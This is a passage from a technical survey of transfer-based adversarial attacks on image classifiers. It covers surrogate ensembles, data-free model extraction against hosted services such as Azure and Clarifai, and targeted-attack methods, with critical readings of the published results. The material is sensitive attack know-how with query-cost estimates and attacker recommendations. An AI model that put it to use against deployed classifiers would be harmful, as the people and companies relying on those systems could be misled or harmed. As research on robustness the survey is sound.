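With $k = 1$ and gaps of 1, 3 and 8 percentage points, three copies would have importances of 88%, 12% and less than 0.1%. The method discards copies with under 60% of the final validation accuracy, then takes the most important copies until they account for 98% of the total importance. In a 100-epoch run of a ResNet-18, about 40 copies account for nearly all the importance, and adding the remaining overfitted copies made the attack transfer worse.

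Li, He and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with I-FGSM as the base. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Method | Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | ResNet-18, Inception-v3, two small transformers | 52.4 | 37.6 |
| AdaEA | the same four | 52.1 | 38.4 |
| LGV | copies of ResNet-18 | 85.2 | 29.1 |
| Checkpoints | copies of ResNet-18 | 89.1 | 33.3 |
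| Checkpoints | copies of ResNet-18 and a small transformer | 91.1 | 61.8 |

The checkpoint attack needs only a single training run and beat equal weighting by almost 37 points on convolutional targets. That comparison favors the checkpoint attack, which averages about 40 gradients per step against four for equal weighting and uses only convolutional copies. LGV is a fairer comparison because it also used 40 copies of a ResNet-18 per step, and the checkpoints beat it by only about four points. On CIFAR-10, their lead over LGV was much larger (99.9% against 62.3%).

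Avoiding overfitted copies could also help because, according to Demontis and colleagues, smoother, more regularised models make better surrogates. But copies of one architecture don't replace a second architecture family. The ResNet-18 checkpoints did worse against transformers than the ordinary four-network ensemble, and adding checkpoints from a small transformer nearly doubled their success against transformers.

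### The re-test with four convolutional surrogates

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, with the usual budget and ten steps. Their averages cover thirteen models, including the four surrogates. Nearly every attack fools the surrogates almost every time, so the last column below gives the average without them. All figures are percentages.

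| Attack | ViT | Swin | HGD | Average, 13 models | Average, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone | 14.5 | 28.1 | 17.9 | 38.3 | 27.7 |
| Equal weighting | 32.2 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| SVRE | 31.5 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| AdaEA | 32.1 | 65.1 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 52.6 |
| CWA | 23.9 | 49.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 43.2 |
| SMER | 33.0 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 51.7 |
| LGV | 28.0 | 55.9 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 44.4 |
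| MBA | 53.7 | 82.1 | 90.8 | 74.1 | 63.0 |

Adding three more surrogates almost doubles the average success rate on the nine other models, but requires four times as many gradient computations. Changing how the surrogates are combined adds little. AdaEA beats equal weighting by 0.3 points on the full average, or three images in a thousand. SVRE and SMER do slightly worse than equal weighting, and CWA does much worse.

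Wang and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform it. The papers that introduced these methods do report gains, so the advantage may depend on the surrogates or the settings. The evidence for SMER comes partly from mixed ensembles, which this test doesn't include. CWA fools ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, on only 87.1% of images, which suggests that its settings were poorly suited to this ensemble.

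MBA's lead is real but hard to interpret. LGV fools Inception-v3 on only 80.6% of images, which is low for a surrogate, so LGV's copies may all come from ResNet-50, as the ghost networks probably do. If the same is true of MBA, its 74.1% comes from one fine-tuned architecture, and the other attacks had an advantage it lacked.

A larger ensemble also doesn't make up for a weak base attack. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, MEF, DRA and OPS each fool ViT more than twice as often as equal weighting does with four surrogates. These methods can be combined with an ensemble, but the table doesn't include any combinations.

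### Theory of ensemble transfer

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the surrogates as a sample from a population of models that also contains the target. The best possible altered image has the highest average loss over the whole population, and the transferability error of any other altered image is how far its average loss falls below that maximum.

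For a two-class model that outputs a number $f(x)$, with labels $y$ of +1 and −1 and a squared loss, the average loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)] - y\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big(f(x)\big)$$

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity, and advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. The equation is correct, but the advice doesn't quite follow from it, because the variance is over the whole population, which the attacker doesn't choose, and a higher average loss doesn't necessarily mean more fooled models.

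Suppose the correct label is +1. If two models both output −0.5, both are wrong, and the average loss is 2.25, with vulnerability at 2.25 and diversity at 0. If they output −2 and +1, only the first is wrong, but the average loss doubles to 4.5 because vulnerability is still 2.25 and diversity adds another 2.25.

Their second result limits the error when the attacker has $N$ surrogates. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

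$$\text{error} \le 4R_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma B^2}{N} \ln \frac{2^{2+1/\gamma} H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_N$ measures how flexibly altered images can fit random patterns of high and low loss across the surrogates, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. $H$ measures how much the surrogates depend on one another and equals 1 if they are independent. α can be any number above 1, and γ is $\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$. For simple fully connected networks, $R_N$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and its upper bound is smaller when the networks' weights are smaller. The formula therefore favours using more surrogates that are simpler and less dependent on each other.

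Allowing for dependence between surrogates is a real advance, because most image models learn from the same few datasets. But the bound gives no useful numerical guarantee for any ensemble in this section. The error can never exceed $B$, and even with independent surrogates, 95% confidence and the most favourable α, the square root alone is larger than $B$ until $N$ passes 91.

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, and used up to 18 at a time to attack a ResNet-18. Attacks that used more surrogates succeeded more often on all three datasets. Diversity contributed little. As the attacks progressed, it was about a tenth the size of the loss, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes fell as the ensemble grew, even though the success rate kept rising.

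### How success grows with the number of surrogates

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how the number of surrogates affects transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 64 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. They combined CWA with random changes to the image's frequencies and ran the attack for 40 steps at half the usual budget (8/255). The attack aimed to make seven target networks outside the ensemble assign a chosen label, such as "cat" or "ship", to each of 100 images.

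Success rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, $T$:

$$\text{success rate} = a \log T + C$$

Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If going from one surrogate to two added eight points, going from 32 to 64 would also add eight, but would take 32 more networks. The slope $a$ depended on the target's architecture, and results for small ensembles varied a lot depending on which networks they contained. The line must eventually flatten, since success can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, the researchers had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see a trend, because attacks with larger budgets soon fooled the targets every time.

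Larger ensembles also worked better against defended targets. The full ensemble's success rate was higher than that of the smallest ensembles by more than 70 points on HGD and more than 30 on DiffPure.

The scaling paper also proves that the shortfall in loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ if the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the target. It acknowledges that networks trained on ImageNet don't meet this condition, and treats the proof as motivation for the experiments. The paper describes the measured loss as falling exponentially, but fits it with a straight line against $\log T$, which declines far more slowly.

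The experiments can't separate the effect of the number of surrogates from the effect of their variety. A random ensemble of 64 contains every architecture in the collection, so it is much more likely than an ensemble of two to include a model close to the target. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this closeness matters a great deal. Adding 62 more ResNets to a pair of ResNets would test the effect of number alone.

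The study may explain why CWA looks useful in one paper and harmful in another. With plain averaging, the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancelled out as the ensemble grew towards 30 networks. The straight-line growth appeared only with SVRE and CWA, while MI-FGSM improved more slowly. Methods that reduce conflict between gradients may therefore help with dozens of surrogates and do little with four. However, MI-FGSM rescales its gradient and uses only the signs, so cancellation would have to worsen the average's direction as well as shrink it to hold the attack back. Several of the researchers also developed CWA, so an independent test with large ensembles would be useful.

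## Building a surrogate without the target's training data

Most of the surrogates described so far were trained on the same images as their targets, but a real attacker may not have those images. Anyone can download a classifier trained on ImageNet, but a company that sorts medical scans or factory parts may keep its training images private.

Without the target's training data, an attacker can build a surrogate in two ways. One is to send images to the target and train the surrogate on its outputs. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can alter any number of images without further queries. The other is to use whatever images are available, with no queries. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) review 164 attacks in *SoK*. They treat query access separately from the attacker's data, and count public pretrained models as a further resource. They give the example of someone who sends malware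 to a victim and can't test it on the victim's classifier first.

### Labelling new images with the target

The original query-based method starts from a few images and multiplies them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, proceed as follows:

1. They collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. They send the images to the target and record the labels.
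3. They train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. They make one new image from each existing one, using the surrogate's gradient.
5. They label the new images with the target, retrain the surrogate on the larger set, and repeat.

If $S_\rho$ is the set after ρ rounds, $O(x)$ the target's label for image $x$, and $F_{O(x)}$ the surrogate's output for that label, then

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)) : x \in S_\rho\}$$

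The method is called Jacobian-based augmentation, after the matrix of derivatives of the surrogate's outputs with respect to the pixel values. For each image, it uses only the matrix row for the label the target assigned. The step size λ is usually 0.1. If the target labels a digit "7" and brightening a pixel raises the surrogate's output for 7, that pixel goes from 0.4 to 0.5 in the new image. The aim is to query the target with images where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so that the surrogate learns the target's decision boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

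The surrogate's training set doubles every round, so $n$ starting images require $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. Starting with 100 images takes 800 queries after three rounds and 102,400 after ten. After the third round, Papernot and colleagues augment only 400 randomly chosen images per round, so ten rounds take 3,600 queries. They also reverse the sign of the step every few rounds, which made the surrogate agree with the target more often.

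The researchers tested the method on digit classifiers hosted by three companies, using FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits when the starting set was 150 MNIST test images, and 78.72% when it was 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The surrogate built from the drawn digits labelled only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. The Amazon and Google results mentioned earlier came from logistic regression surrogates. The rate for Google rose from 88.94% to 97.72% with 2,000 queries instead of 800 and both refinements.

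These were fairly easy targets. The researchers had created the classifiers themselves by uploading MNIST to their own accounts, and Amazon's was a logistic regression. The perturbation budget was nearly five times the 16/255 used in the ImageNet test. Still, the experiments show that the attack works on a model whose weights and architecture the attacker never sees.

The method seems to need more starting images for harder tasks. On a dataset of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, Papernot and colleagues started with 1,000 images and trained a surrogate with 71.42% accuracy. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, started with 100 images, about two per sign, and reached only 12.80%. However, they write the step with the gradient of the loss, which points the opposite way from the gradient in the original formula, so they may not have used quite the same method.

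### A generator that invents the images

An attacker with no starting images can train a second network, a generator, to produce them from random numbers. The attacker trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs, and trains the generator to produce images on which the surrogate and the target still disagree.

The generator is hard to train because the attacker can't backpropagate through the target. Working out which changes to an image would increase the disagreement requires knowing how those changes would affect the target's output.

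Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, mostly avoid the problem by letting the surrogate stand in for the target. Their generator $G$ takes random noise $z$ and a class number $n$, and has a separate branch for each class. For an image $\hat{x} = G(z, n)$ it minimises

$$e^{-d(f_t(\hat{x}),\, f_s(\hat{x}))} + 0.2 \cdot \text{CE}(f_s(\hat{x}), n)$$

where $d$ measures the disagreement between target and surrogate, and CE is the cross-entropy. The first term gets smaller as the disagreement grows. The second rewards images that the surrogate assigns to class $n$, which stops the generator from producing only a few classes. Ideally the target would judge the class, but the surrogate replaces it there because the attacker has the surrogate's gradient. The first term still contains the target's answer, which the generator presumably treats as a constant. DaST therefore needs one query per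 generated image and none for gradients.

Zhou and colleagues tried DaST on the example digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, which they ran as a web service. I-FGSM images made on a surrogate trained only on the target's labels fooled the target 98.35% of the time. The rate was 96.42% with a surrogate trained on the target's probabilities and 66.25% with a network trained on MNIST. The success rate levelled off after about 20 million queries with labels and 2 million with probabilities.

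The Azure result probably overstates how well the method works. The classifier was weak, with 91.93% accuracy on MNIST, and the perturbations were large, averaging about 0.17 per pixel, or 43 levels out of 255. Against a convolutional network the researchers trained themselves, attacks made on the label-only surrogate succeeded 64.61% of the time, compared with 85.70% for attacks made on a network trained on MNIST.

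On CIFAR-10, DaST's surrogates were only 20% to 25% accurate, where guessing gives 10%. Yet 59.71% of the images made on a ResNet-50 trained on the target's probabilities fooled the target, a VGG-16. The rate was about the same for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 (59.18%), though DaST's perturbations were slightly larger. With a VGG-13 surrogate, DaST's rate rose to 93.13%. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10, so the increase may come mostly from the VGG-13's similarity to the target. Still, a surrogate evidently doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, and Papernot and colleagues also found no strong correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and transfer.

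### Estimating the target's gradient with queries

MAZE, an attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, uses extra queries to estimate the gradient that DaST does not use. Testing the effect of each of the generator's millions of weights would be impractical. But the attacker has the generator and can backpropagate through it, so the attacker only needs to estimate the gradient with respect to the generated image, which has 3,072 values for CIFAR-10.

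To estimate that gradient, MAZE nudges the image in $m$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1 and measures how much the disagreement $L$ between surrogate and target changes. With $d$ image values and a small step η, the estimate is

$$\hat{\nabla}_x L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d \cdot \frac{L(x + \eta u_i) - L(x)}{\eta}\, u_i$$

Suppose an image has two values. The true gradient is (3, 1) and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.001 in that direction raises the disagreement by 0.0026. Dividing by the step and multiplying by 2, the number of values, gives 5.2, so the estimate is (3.12, 4.16). The second entry is about four times its true value, but a small step along the estimate would still increase the disagreement. Averaging estimates from more random directions brings the result closer to the true gradient.

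Each estimate takes $m + 1$ queries, one for the image itself and one for each nudged copy. If a round has $N_G$ updates of the generator and $N_C$ of the surrogate, with $B$ images per update, it costs

$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big)$$

queries. The default is 128 × (1 × 11 + 5) = 2,048, and 11 of every 16 queries go to the generator. MAZE also stores the target's answers and retrains the surrogate on them, which costs nothing and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. With 30 million queries, its CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 89.85% accuracy, close to the target's 92.26%.

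*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of estimate with two changes. The first is to the measure of disagreement between the surrogate and the target. MAZE compares their probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose gradient shrinks as the surrogate gets close to the target, leaving the generator less to learn from. Truong and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between logits. Services usually return probabilities, but logits average close to zero, so an attacker can approximate them by taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting the mean. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have logarithms of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and subtracting their mean of −1.42 gives logits of about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy with this measure and 76.7% with the divergence.

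The second change is to estimate the gradient from a single random direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.014 with the true gradient, but measuring the change shows which way along it is uphill. When Truong and colleagues flipped that sign at random half the time, the surrogate's accuracy never passed 20%. Using one direction leaves 71% of the queries for training the surrogate, compared with 31% for ten. With one direction, the surrogate reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries, half as many as with ten.

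The two papers disagree here, as Kariyappa and colleagues found that using a single direction lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Truong and colleagues also failed to reproduce MAZE's results, reaching 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries and without MAZE's code. They acknowledge that their own attack can be sensitive to its settings. They also acknowledge that their query budgets, 2 million for house-number photographs and 20 million for CIFAR-10, exclude the queries spent on tuning. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) continues this line of work.

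MAZE and data-free extraction aim to copy a model, and both papers report the copy's accuracy rather than how well perturbations transfer from it. Given DaST's results on CIFAR-10, accuracy is a poor measure of transfer.

### Images from a diffusion model

Much of the generator's training goes into learning what the target's classes look like. An attacker who knows the class names can now get images of those classes from a public image generator. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a photo of a church", made 200,000 images per dataset and trained a surrogate on them. They then sent some of the images to the target and tuned the surrogate on the labels it returned.

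On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 80.6% accuracy with no queries to the target, about 82% after 5,000 queries, and 87.86% after 200,000, so most of its accuracy came from training on the diffusion images. Without that training, it reached only 47.9% after 5,000 queries.

Shi and colleagues also compared transfer after 150,000 queries, with a target that returned only labels and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Untargeted I-FGSM attacks succeeded 70.79% of the time when made on their surrogate, compared with 55.43% for the best earlier method, 19.54% for data-free extraction and 11.94% for DaST. The last two figures are weak evidence of how those methods perform with more queries, because Truong and colleagues used more than 100 times as many on CIFAR-10. Targeted attacks made on Shi and colleagues' surrogate succeeded 70.72% of the time, which is surprisingly close to the untargeted rate because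 targeted attacks are normally much harder.

The approach does depend on data, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of real pictures. But an attacker can still use it if Stable Diffusion can generate images of the target's classes. It works far better for ordinary animals and vehicles than for defects in one company's circuit boards.

### Surrogates from a handful of images and no queries

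*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) considers an attacker who cannot query the target and has at most 20 images from two classes, including the image to be altered. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorises them, and perturbations made on it hardly transfer. In a test with a perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), eight ImageNet targets still labelled 81.29% of the altered images correctly.

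Li and colleagues instead train an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into features and a decoder turns the features back into an image. They pick one photograph from each class as a prototype and train the network to output that prototype for every image in the class. Every dog photograph should come out as the same dog and every cat photograph as the same cat, so the encoder has to learn what separates the two. Having to produce a whole image also appears to reduce overfitting.

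An autoencoder has no class scores to attack, so Li and colleagues compute a probability from distances. If $r(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$, and $\tilde{x}_j$ is the prototype of class $j$, then

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{-\|r(x) - \tilde{x}_y\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|r(x) - \tilde{x}_j\|^2}}$$

If the output's squared distance is 1 from the dog prototype and 3 from the cat prototype, the probability of dog is 88%. A perturbation that changes the distances to 2.5 and 1.5 lowers it to 27%. The attack runs I-FGSM on this loss for 200 steps. It then uses the result as the guide for 100 steps of ILA, a feature-level attack, on the encoder's output.

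With 20 decoders, each trained on its own pair of prototypes, the attack lowered the eight targets' average accuracy to 31.26%. Images made on a pretrained ResNet-50 lowered it to 36.26%. That is a strong result for 20 photographs, but the ResNet-50 attack used I-FGSM without ILA. ILA usually makes I-FGSM much more effective, so with the same attack, the ResNet-50 images would probably have lowered accuracy further than the decoders' images did.

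Li and colleagues also tested Clarifai's celebrity recogniser, training each surrogate on ten photographs of two people. The table gives the service's percentage accuracy on the altered faces, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. ArcFace is a public face-recognition model, and the version they used was trained on millions of images.

| Budget | Surrogates trained on ten faces | Pretrained ArcFace |
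|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (about 25/255) | 15.40 | 14.29 |
| 0.08 (about 20/255) | 33.67 | 21.85 |

The two are nearly tied at the larger budget, but the pretrained model is 12 points better at the smaller one. The gap might widen further at 16/255, which they didn't test on Clarifai.

### What the queries buy

The methods differ in queries by a factor of thousands:

| Surrogate | What the attacker starts with | Answers needed | Queries |
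|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-based augmentation | about 100 digits | labels | 800 to 6,400 |
| DaST, on Azure | nothing | labels | 20 million |
| DaST, on Azure | nothing | probabilities | 2 million |
| MAZE | nothing | probabilities | 30 million |
| Data-free extraction | nothing | probabilities | 2 to 20 million |
| Diffusion images | class names | labels | 150,000 |
| Prototype autoencoders | 10 to 20 images | none | 0 |
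| Downloaded model | a public model | none | 0 |

At an assumed price of one dollar per thousand images, 20 million queries would cost $20,000, and at ten queries a second they would take 23 days. Zhou and colleagues argue that DaST's queries are hard to trace because every image is different. But generated images may not look like anything a customer would send. Kariyappa and colleagues note that MAZE's images have no clear foreground or background.

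A trained surrogate can be used for any number of images, so the number of queries per image falls as the attacker alters more of them. In Zhou and colleagues' Azure test, an attack that queried the target separately for each image always succeeded and needed about 671 queries per image. At that rate, DaST's 20 million queries would be the smaller total only after nearly 30,000 images. Query attacks can need many more queries on harder targets, though. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) reports about 20,000 queries for one source image on Clarifai's celebrity recogniser. The two totals would then be equal at 1,000 images, if a generator could learn to imitate such a service at all.

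Querying the target with real images is often more efficient than using generated ones, even if the real images come from a different dataset. Kariyappa and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 target to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The resulting surrogate had 82.56% accuracy, seven points below MAZE's, with one six-hundredth of the queries. A few real images can also help a generator need fewer queries. Given 100 of the target's training images, MAZE needed 10 million queries instead of 30 million to reach 90% of the CIFAR-10 target's accuracy, and 1.25 million instead of 30 million for a traffic-sign target.

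Downloading a public model should usually be the first choice. It needs no queries or training, and the attacker can run any of the stronger transfer attacks on it. Liu and colleagues fooled Clarifai's general labelling service this way without knowing its training data, although its labels differed from their models' labels. But most evidence for downloaded models comes from ImageNet targets that share the surrogate's training data, so it is weak evidence about a target trained on private scans. Few of the experiments here compare a synthesised surrogate with a public model trained on different data. In the one that probably does, the Clarifai celebrity experiment, the public model was better.

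If no public model covers the target's classes, the attacker can fine-tune a related one on the target's outputs for real or diffusion-generated images. Without query access, an autoencoder trained on a few real examples may be enough, at least when large perturbations are allowed. Training a generator from scratch makes sense mainly when the attacker has no suitable images and can query the target almost without limit. Such access is possible when the target runs on the attacker's own device, even if its weights are encrypted.

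## Experiments on forcing a chosen label

Most of the success rates given so far are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model picks any of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels. An attacker who wants a specific wrong label, or wants a multimodal model to describe an image in a particular way, needs a targeted attack.

### Why a chosen label is harder

Liu and colleagues changed one photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts in two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it, and mapped the label that each of their five networks gave. The region where the label stayed correct had nearly the same outline for all five. Farther out, the wrong labels differed between networks, and no network gave more than 21 labels across the whole map. A perturbation that moves the image out of the correct region on one network will therefore usually do so on the others,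 but moving in those two directions can't produce most of the 1,000 labels. This helps explain why single-step attacks such as FGSM mostly fail to produce the chosen label even on the surrogate.

Some labels are easier to force than others. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) chose labels by their rank in the prediction for the original image. An attack using cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time when the chosen label ranked second and 25.1% when it ranked last. Testing with high-ranked labels can therefore make a weak attack look strong.

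Zhao and colleagues also ran attacks with no limit on the perturbation, and the resulting images showed recognisable parts of the chosen class. They conclude that targeted transfer relies on features that people can also see. That conclusion may be too strong, because Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled photographs contained enough information about the chosen class, invisible to people, for a new network to learn from.

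### Why cross-entropy stalls

A targeted attack usually lowers the cross-entropy for the chosen label. Let $z_j$ be the surrogate's logit for class $j$, $t$ the chosen label and $p_t$ its probability. The loss and its derivative are

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t$$

When the surrogate gives the chosen label a probability of 10%, the derivative is −0.9. At 99.9% it is −0.001, which is 900 times smaller. The surrogate soon becomes this confident, and after that, Zhao and colleagues argue, further steps achieve little. They propose maximising the chosen logit itself:

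$$L_{logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

A probability can't exceed 1, but a logit has no such ceiling, so the derivative stays the same however confident the surrogate becomes.

This explanation has a gap, because the attacks use only the signs of the gradient. The gradient's size can matter through momentum, but MI-FGSM as Dong and colleagues defined it divides each gradient by its norm, which would cancel the shrinkage. Some targeted attacks skip that division. The algorithm in *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), for example, adds up the raw gradients. Suppose the running total for a pixel value is +2.0 after 20 steps, and every later gradient is −0.001. After 280 more steps the total is still +1.72, so the attack never reverses direction on that pixel value.

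The two losses also point in different directions. With respect to the pixels, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla_x z_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

Dividing by the norm removes the factor $1-p_t$ but leaves the sum over the other classes. Cross-entropy therefore uses part of the budget to push down the classes the surrogate currently ranks next, and the target may rank different ones there. The logit loss ignores the other classes. Zhao and colleagues also found that an older loss, based on the gap between the chosen logit and the highest other logit, did consistently worse than the logit loss, which fits this second explanation.

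*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) takes the opposite view. It shows that over many steps the logit loss also raises the logits of other classes, and argues that the gap between the chosen label's logit and the others matters. One of its remedies is to shrink all the logits before computing cross-entropy. With only two classes, a lead of 10 gives the chosen label a probability of 99.995%. Dividing the logits by 5 reduces the lead to 2 and the probability to 88%, so the gradient stays usable. In later tests by Zeng and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this approach had an average success rate of 39.9%, little better than the 38.6% for the logit loss.

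### Three hundred steps

Earlier targeted attacks usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer. Zhao and colleagues ran up to 300 steps of 2/255, with a budget of 16/255, momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rates in per cent were:

| Target | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
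| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |

On DenseNet-121, the losses perform almost equally after 20 steps but are 30 points apart after 300, so most of the difference does not show up in short tests. The extra steps take only about three seconds per image. Random resizing was also important, since momentum or smoothing alone barely improved targeted success.

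The logit loss still performs poorly when the surrogate is poor. With VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as the surrogate, its success rate never exceeded 13.2% on another network. It also adds little when the attacker has surrogates closely related to the target. In a test with several such surrogates, cross-entropy averaged 87.7% after 100 steps and the logit loss averaged 88.1%.

### Printing the image on an object

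People can recognise a picture printed on a cushion, even when it is bent and partly in shadow. Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, reason that an image which really looks like the chosen class to a model should pass the same test. Their attack, ODI, does the following at each step:

1. It picks a package, a pillow or a book at random as a 3D model.
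2. It pastes the current image onto the object's surface and gives the rest of the surface a random colour.
3. It chooses a random camera position and lighting, renders the object and adds a random background.
4. It computes the gradient of the logit loss on the rendered picture and carries it back through the renderer to the flat image.

The target receives only the flat image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ODI raised success on Inception-v3 from 32.4% with random resizing to 67.4%. Byun and colleagues report that average success over all surrogates and targets rose from 28.3% for the best earlier methods to 47.0%. But the 47.0% includes variance tuning, which increases the time per image from under ten seconds to about a minute. ODI alone averages about 38%.

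Success depends heavily on the choice of object. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, pillows alone gave 64.1% success and T-shirts 23.5%. The final set of three objects did better than all six that the researchers tried. They apparently chose this set by its success on the targets, which a real attacker couldn't measure without querying them.

### Mixing in clean features

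An attack can reach its chosen label by exaggerating a few features that the surrogate relies on and the target may ignore. Clean feature mixup (CFM), from Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, makes this harder by diluting the features during the attack. It first runs a batch of unaltered photographs through the surrogate and stores their features at the deeper layers. At each step, every one of those layers has a 10% chance of replacing its features $h$ with

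$$h' = (1-a)\,h + a\,h^{clean}$$

where $h^{clean}$ comes from a randomly chosen photograph in the batch. The share $a$ is a random number between 0 and 0.75, drawn separately for each channel (one pattern's grid of activations). If an activation is 6 on the altered image and 2 on the stored photograph, a share of 0.5 passes 4 to the next layer.

Stored features from the same photograph pull the prediction back towards the correct label, much like the dilution in ILPD, while those from another photograph pull it towards a third label. The perturbation has to overcome both effects, so it should draw on more kinds of feature. In a test with a slightly robust surrogate, mixing in only the image's own features gave an average success rate of 55.7%, and including other images' features raised it to 61.9%.

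With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM reached 84.7% on VGG-16, compared with 65.4% for random resizing and 78.3% for ODI. CFM took 3.7 seconds per image, while ODI took nine. On ViT, CFM reached only 4.3%. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) builds on CFM by mixing perturbations, as well as clean features, into the features.

### Attacking every part of the image

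Models may also rely on different parts of an image to identify the chosen class. Zeng and colleagues studied this with attention maps, which highlight the image regions that most support a label. They used VGG-16 to make an image that would be classified as a marmoset, a small monkey. The map for VGG-16 highlighted an area near the bottom of a flower crown, while the map for a ResNet-50 highlighted the lower right of the picture, and the ResNet-50 didn't classify the image as a marmoset.

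Their Everywhere attack therefore tries to put evidence for the chosen label all over the image. At each step it divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid and picks nine of the 16 blocks. For each block picked, it makes a copy of the image that shows only that block and fills the rest with the dataset's average colour. It then attacks the nine copies and the whole image together, all with the same chosen label.

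Zeng and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how much of the target's highlighted region the surrogate's region covered. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, coverage rose from 0.378 to 0.645. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because coverage rises whenever the surrogate's region gets bigger, and would be 1 for every target if the surrogate highlighted the whole image.

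The success rates are more convincing. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding the scheme raised the logit loss's average success rate from 38.6% to 49.7% and CFM's from 60.9% to 69.8%. But the Everywhere version computed ten times as many gradients over the same 200 steps, so some of the gain may come simply from averaging more of them.

### The 2026 results from a ResNet-50

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks, and several designed for untargeted use, on the common ImageNet images with 300 steps. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent.

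| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | HGD | AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 22.8 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.1 |
| ODI | 98.8 | 21.3 | 5.4 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
| CFM | 99.1 | 54.2 | 21.6 | 54.2 | 0.2 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 64.2 | 23.0 | 56.3 | 0.2 |
| BSR | 100.0 | 27.2 | 4.4 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| DeCoWA | 100.0 | 20.7 | 7.2 | 27.5 | 0.1 |
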